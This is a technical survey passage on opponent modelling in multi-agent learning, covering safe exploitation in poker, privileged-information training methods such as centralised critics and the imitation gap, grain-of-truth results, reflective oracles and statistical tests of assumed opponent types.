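Poker researchers have developed methods for exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while limiting the loss from misjudging that opponent. These methods apply to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below that value when the opponent plays the best response to it.

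Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed that a best response to one opponent can lose heavily to others. They observed several programs playing Texas hold'em, built a model of each and computed a response to it. One program, A60, was so weak that the response to it won 2.17 small bets per hand. That response lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. An approximate equilibrium strategy won only 0.093 against A60 but did not lose to any program in the test.

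Small errors in the model do less damage. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a full best response loses only a little if every probability in the model is close enough to the truth. In Johanson and colleagues' tests, a response designed for one program still won 75 against a very similar program, compared with 106 for the response designed for that second program.

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as it likes. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model. In their poker tests, giving up a small part of the winnings often greatly reduced exploitability.

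An agent can also limit its risk to what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm published a method for this in 2015, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running total of "gifts", the amounts it can be sure of having gained from those mistakes. It plays a riskier strategy only if that strategy's exploitability is no greater than the total, so its expected payoff over the whole match never falls below the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method for large games in which only an approximate equilibrium is available. The guarantee then becomes the approximate strategy's worst-case payoff.

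Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no gifts. Every strategy earns zero on average against a player who picks each move with equal probability, so no choice counts as a mistake. HBA's higher winning rate against the exhibition visitors therefore came with a risk that this method would not have allowed.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed limit on losses instead. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in broad groups of situations and looks for clear differences from equilibrium play. It builds a cautious model from these differences and computes restricted responses to it. Before using a response, the program calculates exactly how much it could lose to a perfect opponent, and rejects the response if that loss exceeds the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected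 loss above the limit.

Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 flawed opponents, the program won an average of 0.209 chips per hand late in each 800-hand match. A player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly would have won 1.169. A player that switched at random between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model won 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it. When they set an opponent to exploit the program on every hand, the program stayed within its limit. Without the limit, it lost 1.79 chips per hand.

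This safety makes the program slow to act on small weaknesses. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about a thousand relevant observations to be sure of the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations in each group. Of 12 opponents with small weaknesses spread over many decisions, the program exploited one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. The exact check also requires a game small enough to search completely.

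The guarantee does not extend to teamwork, because no strategy can ensure a good result if a teammate keeps choosing badly. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) offers a different kind of protection for repeated games where the players' interests partly conflict. The agent searches for a method that works well against its opponent's class. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, so that opponents have no incentive to exploit it.

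## Training with information the agent will not have when it acts

HBA relies on a designer to list the types, and the selectors in the pursuit game rely on a library of trained responses. An agent can instead learn to handle hidden types by playing many simulated games against them. The simulator has a complete record of each episode, including the state of the world, every agent's observations and actions, and the policy index k, while the deployed agent has only its own history. Information that is available in training but not when the agent acts is called privileged information.

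A popular way to use such a record is centralised training with decentralised execution, which Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse in detail. Training draws on data from all the agents, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The acting policy π(a | h) still uses only the history, but other parts of the training program can use privileged information in three main ways:

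| Use | Role of the privileged information | What the agent keeps when it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction target | It is the correct answer that a network must predict from the agent's own history | The network that reads the history |
| Critic | It helps estimate future reward, so that training can judge the agent's actions | Nothing from the critic |
| Teacher | It lets a better-informed policy choose actions for the agent to copy | A student policy that reads only the history |

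### Reconstructing what the other agent sees and does

Papoudakis and colleagues use reconstruction targets in a method called Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). In each training episode, the other agent follows one of K fixed policies, all equally likely. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest average return:

(1/K) · Σₖ J(π, ρₖ)

The maximum of this average is V_hidden with p(k) = 1/K, so even perfect training cannot do better than V_hidden. At each step of an episode, LIAM works as follows:

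1. A recurrent neural network, the encoder, takes in the controlled agent's latest observation and previous action. It updates a list of numbers, m, that summarises the history so far.
2. The policy receives the current observation and m, and chooses an action.
3. During training only, a second network, the decoder, uses m to guess the other agent's current observation z and action b.
4. The training program compares these guesses with the recorded truth and adjusts both networks.

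With ẑ as the guessed observation and q as the probabilities that the decoder gives to the other agent's actions, the loss over an episode of H steps is

L = (1/H) · Σₜ [ (ẑₜ − zₜ)² − log q(bₜ | mₜ) ]

The first term penalises errors in the guessed observation, and the second penalises giving a low probability to the action the other agent took. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the second term is smallest when q equals P(b | h), the prediction Bayes' rule would give. LIAM therefore approximates this prediction without a list of types or a model of how each type behaves.

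The policy learns from rewards at the same time, but its updates do not change the encoder. After training, the designer discards the decoder, and the agent no longer needs data from the other agent.

### How well LIAM works

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, with ten policies for the other agents in each and five training runs per method:

- **Double speaker-listener:** Two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They send each other messages, and different partners use different messages for the same colour.
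- **Level-based foraging:** Two agents collect four items of food on a 20 × 20 grid. The controlled agent sees only four cells in each direction, while its partner sees the whole grid.
- **Predator-prey:** The controlled agent is the prey and sees only its surroundings. It loses a point if at least two of the three predators catch it together, but gains one if a predator catches it alone.

One baseline, a full-information model, continued to receive the other agents' observations and actions during play. Another had no explicit model of the other agents, and its recurrent policy could learn about them only through rewards. In all three games, LIAM's average return was closer to that of the full-information model than to that of the second baseline.

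Papoudakis and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the other agent's policy, with k as the label, and gave its output to the acting policy. This did almost as well as LIAM in the speaker-listener game, where the policies send clearly different messages. In the other two games, the classifier could not tell the policies apart, and returns were lower.

Even in the speaker-listener game, the classifier fell further behind when Papoudakis and colleagues combined ten ways of sending messages with ten ways of moving to make 100 policies. Two partners can use the same messages but have different labels, so a classifier has to learn distinctions that may not matter for the agent's choice. LIAM's summaries contained information the agent could use, such as its own colour, which it could work out from its partner's behaviour. They did not group clearly by policy.

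In one episode, the controlled agent was red. At first, the decoder gave each of the three colours a value of about 0.3. By step 7 the decoder favoured blue, and the agent started moving towards the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages and observing how its partner moved, and after step 10 the agent turned towards the red landmark. Over many episodes, the decoder identified both the agent's colour and the partner's actions with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps.

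Papoudakis and colleagues then changed parts of LIAM, again in the speaker-listener game. Returns fell significantly if the decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions. They also fell if the encoder received only the controlled agent's observations or only its actions, because the agent learns about its partner by seeing how the partner responds to messages. The worst version reconstructed only the controlled agent's own data. This is good evidence that the privileged targets helped, although these tests cover only one game.

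LIAM requires the other agent's actions to affect what the controlled agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder can learn only an average over everything the other agent might be doing. LIAM's main tests used the same ten policies as training, so they do not measure performance with unfamiliar partners. *Reinformed Dreamer*, a 2026 paper on learning a predictive model of the environment, notes that its field still lacks a detailed theoretical explanation of why privileged targets help.

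### Larger games and mixed types

When the other agent could be in either of two distant places, the guess that minimizes LIAM's expected squared error is a point between them, where the agent may never be. The model in *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (Ye, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts several possible locations, with a probability and a margin of error for each. An extra term in the loss keeps these possibilities distinct.

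Their program combines sightings from a team of trackers to locate a smuggler or an escaped prisoner, on maps of roughly 1,000 × 1,000 cells. On average, its log-likelihood, a score based on the probability it gave to the true location, was 31.68% better than the other methods they tested. The result concerns prediction, so it does not show that the trackers would earn more reward.

Training can also teach the wrong response to a group of similar partners. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, give the example of a pet boarding shop with two ways of caring for cats. Plan 1 satisfies 600 of 1,000 customers and plan 2 satisfies 500 of 1,000, yet plan 2 is better for both kittens and adult cats. The following numbers would produce this result:

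| | Adult cats | Kittens | All cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Plan 2 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Plan 1 looks better only because the shop used it mostly on adult cats, which are easier to please. Xing and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the training data so that each kind of partner counts equally for every policy the agent tries. With equal numbers of kittens and adults, plan 1 would satisfy 45% of customers and plan 2 about 61%. The correction needs privileged information during training, namely a record of which kind of partner produced each result.

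### What an informed teacher never demonstrates

Copying a teacher is often easier than learning from rewards, especially when rewards are rare. But a teacher that already knows the other agent's type has no reason to test how that agent responds in order to identify its type, so the student never sees this kind of testing.

Suppose the other agent in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player. A teacher that knows the type always defects against the cooperator, scoring 200 points, and cooperates with the tit-for-tat player until the last round, scoring 101. In round 1, a student that learns from records of these games copies the teacher's average behaviour and defects half the time.

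In the records, the teacher defects in round 1 only against an unconditional cooperator. The student therefore keeps defecting after its own random defection, even against a tit-for-tat opponent. If it cooperates first, it continues to cooperate until the last round, even with an unconditional cooperator. If the student also keeps defecting in situations the teacher never reached, its average over the four equally likely cases is (200 + 101 + 101 + 2) / 4 = 101. Defecting once, cooperating once and then responding to the result would earn an average of 149.5.

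Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that the student learns by copying it the imitation gap. They prove that, for each observation o, a perfectly trained student learns

π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

Here o and s can include everything the student and teacher have seen so far. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over situations that look the same to it, weighted by how often they occur in training. More data or a larger network does not remove the gap.

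In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first is worth 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent must learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked, and one of them is worth 2 while the other two are worth −2 each. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know which door that is, so it learns to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3. Further training with rewards may not help much, because the student must first unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance.

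Copying the teacher can also make the student's search slow. In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student starts ten steps from each end and can see only one step ahead. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there, so the student learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. This takes 81 steps on average, while walking steadily in either direction would bring an end into view after nine.

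Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary policy only by imitation. The student mostly copies the teacher where that policy can reproduce the teacher's action, and learns mostly from rewards elsewhere. Across 13 tasks, ADVISOR generally did better than imitation, reinforcement learning or fixed combinations of the two. However, the student still has to discover useful tests through its own rewards.

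Other methods change the teacher so that the student can copy it. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward when it acts in ways the student cannot match. *RAIL* (2026) also trains such teachers, and states that the gap is zero if, given the student's observation, the teacher's action does not depend on anything else the teacher sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a teacher could not act on the type until the history had revealed it.

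*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) keeps the informed teacher but adds prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring, so that the agent can weigh exploring against copying the teacher. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same problem in image recognition, where the teacher receives a close-up of the relevant part of a picture. The teacher demonstrates only what to answer after seeing the close-up, but the student must also learn when it needs a closer look and where to look.

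### Critics that see the type but not the history

Many reinforcement learning programs train an actor network, which is the policy, together with a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. The designer discards the critic after training, so giving it the hidden type or the full state seems safe.

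A problem arises if the critic receives this information instead of the agent's history. Consider a two-step version of the matching game. In step 1, the agent can give up 0.1 of reward to see which side the other agent will play. In step 2, it receives a reward of 1 if it matches that side. The expected return is 0.9 if the agent looks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it should look.

| Critic's input | Estimated value of looking | Estimated value of not looking |
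| --- | --- | --- |
| Type only | v − 0.1 | v |
| Type and history | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 |

The type-only critic gives the second step the same estimate, v, whether or not the agent has looked, because its input is the same in both cases. If training scores the first action by its immediate reward plus v, looking always scores 0.1 lower than not looking, so training steers the agent away from the better choice.

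Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, identified two general faults in critics that see only the state:

- **The value may be undefined.** An agent with memory can reach the same state with different histories and then act differently. Which histories are likely depends on the time step, so the state alone generally has no fixed value.
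- **The value may be biased.** Two histories can give the agent the same belief about the state but lead it to act differently. A state-only critic gives both the same average value, although the returns that follow them differ.

They corrected both faults by giving the critic the history as well. If x is the full hidden state, including the type, the new critic's values average to the correct value for each history:

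V(h) = E[ V(h, x) | h ]

This also corrects the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy to increase its return. Each term in the gradient multiplies an action's value by ∇ log π(a | h), which measures how the policy's parameters affect that action's probability. Since ∇ log π(a | h) does not depend on x, averaging over x gives the same gradient as using a critic that sees only the history.

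Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each. The state-only critic was competitive on just one. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must first visit a priest to learn which of two exits is good. Only the critic with both history and state produced agents that solved these tasks. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains the same failure in a two-agent version of the tiger game. A state-only critic has one value for each position of the tiger, however often the agents have listened, so the agents learn to open a door without knowing where the tiger is.

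### Why a privileged critic can still help

In theory, giving the critic the other agents' observations and actions does not help the actors coordinate. Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic with every agent's history gives each actor the same expected gradient as a critic with only that actor's history. They illustrate this with a game in which two agents earn 11 if both choose action 1, but lose 30 if one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2. If the second agent chooses among its three actions at random, the first agent's actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, so training favours action 3 even if the critic correctly estimates the payoff for every pair of actions.

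The extra information also makes individual gradient estimates more variable. Lyu and colleagues still recommend combining history and state, because this avoids bias and usually works well in practice. They found no significant difference between critics on most popular benchmarks, many of which hide too little information for the bias to matter.

If a privileged critic does not change the expected gradient, its advantage must come from making learning easier. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains one way this can happen. An agent's memory usually keeps only part of its history, so two histories that call for different beliefs can produce the same memory. This causes errors in a critic that sees only the memory, which a critic that also sees the state avoids. The proof applies to simple linear critics and a fixed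 rule for updating the memory, so it gives only indirect support for the same benefit in neural networks that learn what to remember.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates how large such errors can be in a small model. A critic that sees only part of the state overestimates the curvature of the value by a factor of 15. An actor trained with this critic moves away from its best setting even if it starts there, whereas a critic given the full state follows the true gradient in that model.

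*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient stays unbiased when the critic receives the history and any signal that depends on the hidden state, so the critic does not need the full state. The policy index k is such a signal, so a designer can give it to the critic without recording anything else about the other agent.

More information can even make the critic's task harder. In one of Ebi and colleagues' experiments, a critic given four of the state's five features, including the two that mainly determine the reward, scored 123,000 on a measure of total reward over training. A critic given all five scored 119,000, and one with no privileged information scored 106,000. The difference between the first two is small compared with the variation between runs. Across 12 standard tasks, critics given selected signals often matched or beat critics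 given the full state, although an ordinary critic did best on one task.

*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that know the other agent's policy. A drone with a camera has ten seconds to catch another drone, which follows one of four fixed policies. The critic receives the positions of both drones and the identity of the evader's policy, but the pursuer's policy does not.

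Louette and colleagues also simplify the critic by giving it the hidden state and the actor's memory, so they don't have to train a second network to read the history. They prove that these inputs are enough for an unbiased gradient, because the actor's future choices depend on the past only through its memory, and the hidden state determines how the world responds. The memory alone would not be enough, since the agent can have the same memory in different states.

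Over 20 runs per method, this critic matched or beat one with a separate history network and learned faster. The state-only critic did about as well in an open arena but slightly worse when a wall could hide the evader, where the pursuer's next move depends more on what it remembers. The small difference suggests the bias may matter little if the agent does not need to gather much information before acting.

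The proof requires the evader's behaviour to depend only on the state that the critic receives. If the evader acts on its own memory, that state must include the memory. The proof also does not cover an evader that is still learning.

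## When the true policy is not in the assumed type set

Bayes' rule only compares the types in the agent's set with one another. If none of them matches the true policy, the agent's belief usually still concentrates on one, and the agent can become almost certain of the wrong type.

Suppose the other agent plays Left with probability 0.6 in every round, regardless of past moves. The controlled agent considers only two types, one that plays Left with probability 0.9 and one that plays it with probability 0.1, and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. As in the earlier three-action example, action a yields 10 against Left and −10 against Right, b yields the reverse, and c always yields 4. The table shows how the controlled agent's belief changes if exactly 60% of the moves it sees are Left.

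| Rounds seen | Belief in the 0.9 type | Predicted chance of Left | Payoff the agent expects from a | True average payoff of a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 8.0 | 2 |

The agent begins with c, the best action. After five rounds it has switched to a, and from then on it averages 2 per round instead of 4. Further evidence makes the agent more confident but does not correct its error.

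As in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, moves of opposite kinds cancel out. Left is more common, so the odds in favour of the 0.9 type keep growing. If the true policy ρ* and the types all ignore history, belief concentrates on the type with the smallest value of

D(k) = Σ_b ρ*(b) · ln[ ρ*(b) / ρₖ(b) ]

This is the average evidence per round for the true policy over type k. It is 0.31 nats for the 0.9 type and 0.75 nats for the 0.1 type. The agent therefore settles on the type that predicts least badly, which may be a poor guide to action. Albrecht and colleagues stress that a belief close to 1 shows only that the other types in the set have done worse, not that the type is correct.

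Types that never act at random fail more visibly. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the other agent alternates between L and R, starting with L. The agent modelling it considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. The L in round 1 rules out the first type and the L in round 3 rules out the second, so no type is left with positive probability.

### The grain of truth

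The agent avoids this trap if its prior gives some weight, however small, to the other agent's true policy, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that players who meet this condition learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) and *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed how hard the condition can be to meet.

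All three results concern infinitely repeated games in which the players see every past action and maximise their discounted payoffs exactly. Their other assumptions differ:

| Result | Assumption about beliefs | Assumption about the game | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalai and Lehrer | Anything that can happen under the true policies has positive probability under each player's belief. Positive weight on the true policies is enough. | Each player knows its own payoffs | Predictions become accurate, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium |
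| Nachbar | Each player can learn to predict any policies from a broad set that doesn't favour particular outcomes | No player has a weakly dominant action, and players are impatient. In some games, such as matching pennies, any degree of patience will do. | The set cannot contain a best response for both players |
| Foster and Young | None. Players may use any learning rule based on observed actions. | A two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all require randomising over every action, with small random changes to the payoffs that only the player concerned sees | With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to equilibrium |

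Even a small grain of truth is enough. If the agent gives the true policy a prior of w, it assigns every history at least w times its true probability. The expected evidence against its predictions over the whole game therefore cannot exceed ln(1/w) nats, which is 4.6 nats for a prior of 1%. The agent in the example exceeds that limit after about 15 rounds because its type set does not include the true policy.

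Kalai and Lehrer's players can stay wrong about moves that nobody makes, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach is also approximate. Levy (2014) showed in *Limits to rational learning* that convergence to exact equilibria can fail under Kalai and Lehrer's strong definition of convergence.

If the other agent follows a simple fixed policy, a designer may be able to include it in the type set. This is harder when the other agent is also a Bayesian learner, because its policy is then a best response to its own beliefs, and the controlled agent's type set has to include that best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

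*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any belief about which of its members an agent faces. Each policy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. After both players have defected, an agent that considers tit-for-tat likely and cares enough about later rounds should cooperate once to restore cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class does this, since tit-for-tat would copy the other player's defection.

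### The conflict between predicting and optimising

No agent can learn to predict every possible opponent. Nachbar gives a short proof for an opponent with two actions. For any rule that predicts the opponent's next move, there is an opponent that with certainty plays Left when the rule gives Left a probability of at most one half, and Right otherwise. The predicted probability is then off by at least one half in every round.

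Any type set that an agent can learn from must therefore leave some policies out. Nachbar considered sets that a cautious player might choose without assuming an equilibrium, such as all policies that depend only on the last ten rounds. Nachbar required that the choice of set not depend on the payoffs, and that it treat all players alike and all actions alike. The set must include trivial variants of its members, such as the same policy with Left and Right swapped, and must not shrink when a player gains an action. If it contains a policy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic policy that picks only actions the random policy could pick.

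The argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where two players each show a side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point if the sides match and loses one if they don't:

1. Suppose that some deterministic policy s in the set is player 1's best response to its belief.
2. Player 2 can beat s in every round by always showing the opposite side. This counter-policy is a trivial variant of s, so the set includes it.
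3. If player 1 could learn to predict the counter-policy, it would foresee its losses and abandon s, since tossing its coin would at least average zero. But then s would not be its best response.

Player 1 therefore cannot both learn to predict every policy in the set and find a best response in it. Randomising does not help, because a random policy is a best response only if every deterministic policy it might follow is also a best response. For example, if the set contains all policies with a ten-round memory, a player who can predict them all needs a policy outside the set to take advantage of its predictions. When both players reason this way, each may use a policy the other did not consider. Nachbar claims only that caution does not guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail.

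Foster and Young make no assumption about beliefs, but they do require payoffs to be uncertain. In their version of matching pennies, the winner receives an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides come up. Neither player knows how much the other values these prizes.

If player A is certain to show Heads and player B predicts this, B has a definite best reply. If A predicts that reply, A will want to switch to Tails. Both predictions can therefore be right only if at least one player randomises. But a rational player randomises only when Heads and Tails are worth exactly the same to it. For B to randomise when it puts the chance of Heads at 12.7%, for example, its values for the four prizes must satisfy one exact equation. Only finitely many sequences of past moves are possible at any time, so only finitely many predictions are possible, whereas the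 values come from a continuous range. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero. This argument covers players who care only about the present round, and Foster and Young's full proof extends the result to players who look ahead.

The result depends on strict maximisation, in which a player never chooses an action that is even slightly worse than the best one available. It also concerns what the players themselves can predict, so Foster and Young note that each player's average behaviour may still look like equilibrium play to an outside observer.

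### Learning only what rational players do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. A player needs to be able to predict only the play that results when everyone responds optimally to their beliefs, not every policy in the set.

In one of Norman's examples, two players each choose H or T and earn nothing if they choose the same. If player 1 always plays H, the opponent that defeats this policy in Nachbar's argument also always plays H, so both earn nothing. A rational opponent who could predict player 1 would never do this, so player 1 need not prepare for it. In matching pennies, by contrast, the opponent who beats player 1 is winning, and the conflict remains, at least for players who care little about the future.

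Norman proves that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. The set must contain a nearly optimal response for each player, and the players must be able to learn to predict the play that these responses produce. Both conditions can hold in many coordination games, for instance when each player believes that the other's policy uses only a limited number of past rounds and that all such policies are equally likely. The limit must be large enough, and both players must know it.

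Norman also cites Noguchi's 2015 work on games with slightly perturbed payoffs. In these games, some priors guarantee convergence to an approximate equilibrium if players choose almost optimally instead of exactly optimally and their policies are not too complex. Foster and Young's result does not cover such players.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each must simulate the other simulating it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a hypothetical oracle that avoids this loop. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also query the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random.

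This freedom prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the opposite of the answer. The only consistent answer is a coin toss, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

Leike and colleagues use the class of all policies that a program with such an oracle can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. An agent can therefore give positive weight to opponents who reason exactly as it does.

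In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up showing each side about half the time.

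This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the oracle breaks an assumption of each:

- **Nachbar:** Some random policies in the class have no deterministic counterpart in it.
- **Foster and Young:** Payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make two actions worth exactly the same.

When the players do not know the rules, even a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they reach equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player wins a round when the coins match and the other wins when they differ. The first repeats Heads, Heads, Tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always shows Heads and wins one third. Either could win more by changing its policy, but each has a prior under which any change would almost certainly lead to zero reward forever, so neither tries. Leike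 and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. The extra exploration leads to approximate equilibrium in any computable game.

A program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but it cannot compute the oracle exactly or determine how close an approximation is. All players must also consult the same oracle, which amounts to some coordination before the game starts. Nachbar wanted to explain equilibrium without such coordination. The construction shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but it does not give a designer a way to choose which types to include.

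### Agents that predict themselves

In the belief updates used so far, the agent's own actions are not evidence about the other agent's type. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its embedded agents consider hypotheses about a whole "universe" that includes themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. If such an agent thinks the other agent runs a similar program, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

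Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability q. Cooperating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q. Cooperation is better when q is above 0.75. Against an exact copy, q is 1, and the agent expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. It recommends defecting even against a copy of oneself, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict, but philosophers still dispute it.

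The grain of truth condition here is that an agent's hypotheses include the true universe. When they do, its predictions become accurate, and agents of this kind converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. An agent that wrongly expects similarity can cooperate with a defector and earn −1.

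Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, together with a prior that gives more weight to simpler universes, to satisfy the condition for a broad class. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight.

### Completing a task with the wrong types

An agent may still complete its task even if its designer cannot guarantee a grain of truth. Albrecht and colleagues analyse this for tasks where only completion counts. They compare an ideal version of the planning method HBA, which always knows the true types, with an ordinary version that relies on the types the designer assumed.

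In the example where the other agent alternates between L and R, suppose that the task is to choose the same action as the other agent once. If the agent assumes two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R, each type is wrong about half the time. But both correctly predict R in round 2, so the agent finishes by then. If it instead assumes only a type that repeats R, L, it chooses the wrong action every time and never finishes, although it always expects to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a type set critical if it can keep the agent from finishing in this way.

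They define four guarantees of increasing strength:

1. If the ideal agent has some chance of completing the task, so does the ordinary one.
2. If the ideal agent is certain to complete it, so is the ordinary one.
3. Any minimum probability of completion that holds for the ideal agent holds for the ordinary one.
4. The same is true of completion within any given number of steps.

The strongest guarantee holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two versions. This means the game's states can be sorted into groups so that both versions start in the same group, no group mixes finished and unfinished states, and from any two states in the same group, the two versions have equal probabilities of moving to each group next. The two agents may choose different actions and pass through different states, as long as their progress matches. For example, a type that wrongly predicts which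 of two equally long routes a teammate will take does no harm if the agent's response leads to the finish just as quickly.

Existing software can check this condition efficiently, but the check requires knowing the true types. A designer can therefore test a small type set against a particular list of policies, but not against an unknown policy. The check also covers only whether and when the task is completed, so it does not apply to tasks where the amount of reward along the way matters.

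### Testing a type during play

An agent can check a type against the evidence without comparing it to other types. In the opening example, the agent has seen 12 Left moves and 8 Right moves, and its belief in the 0.9 type is 0.9998. Yet that type would produce 8 or more Right moves in only about one in 2,400 20-round games.

This calculation is easy because the type's probabilities never change. A type that reacts to history may predict different probabilities in every round, so simple counts are not enough. Albrecht and colleagues developed a test that works for such types:

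1. After each round, record the other agent's action and the probabilities that the type gave to each possible action.
2. Draw an action from those probabilities as well, to build up an imaginary record of how the type might have played.
3. Score both records by how well they fit the type. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the most likely action. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the type predicted it.
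4. Generate more imaginary records, 50 in most of the experiments, to learn how much the scores differ by chance when the type is correct.
5. Reject the type if the real difference would be very unlikely. The experiments used a threshold of 0.01.

The test can also check the agent's whole belief by treating the weighted average of its types as a single type. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) distinguishes this from model selection, which needs at least two candidate models. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, even with 20 possible actions.

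Albrecht and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of time steps at which the test made the right decision. They first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which agents acted at random with probabilities that changed every step. Half the hypotheses were correct. Accuracy was often close to 100%, but the score based only on action frequencies was very poor at detecting wrong types because the average frequencies of all these random agents became the same over time.

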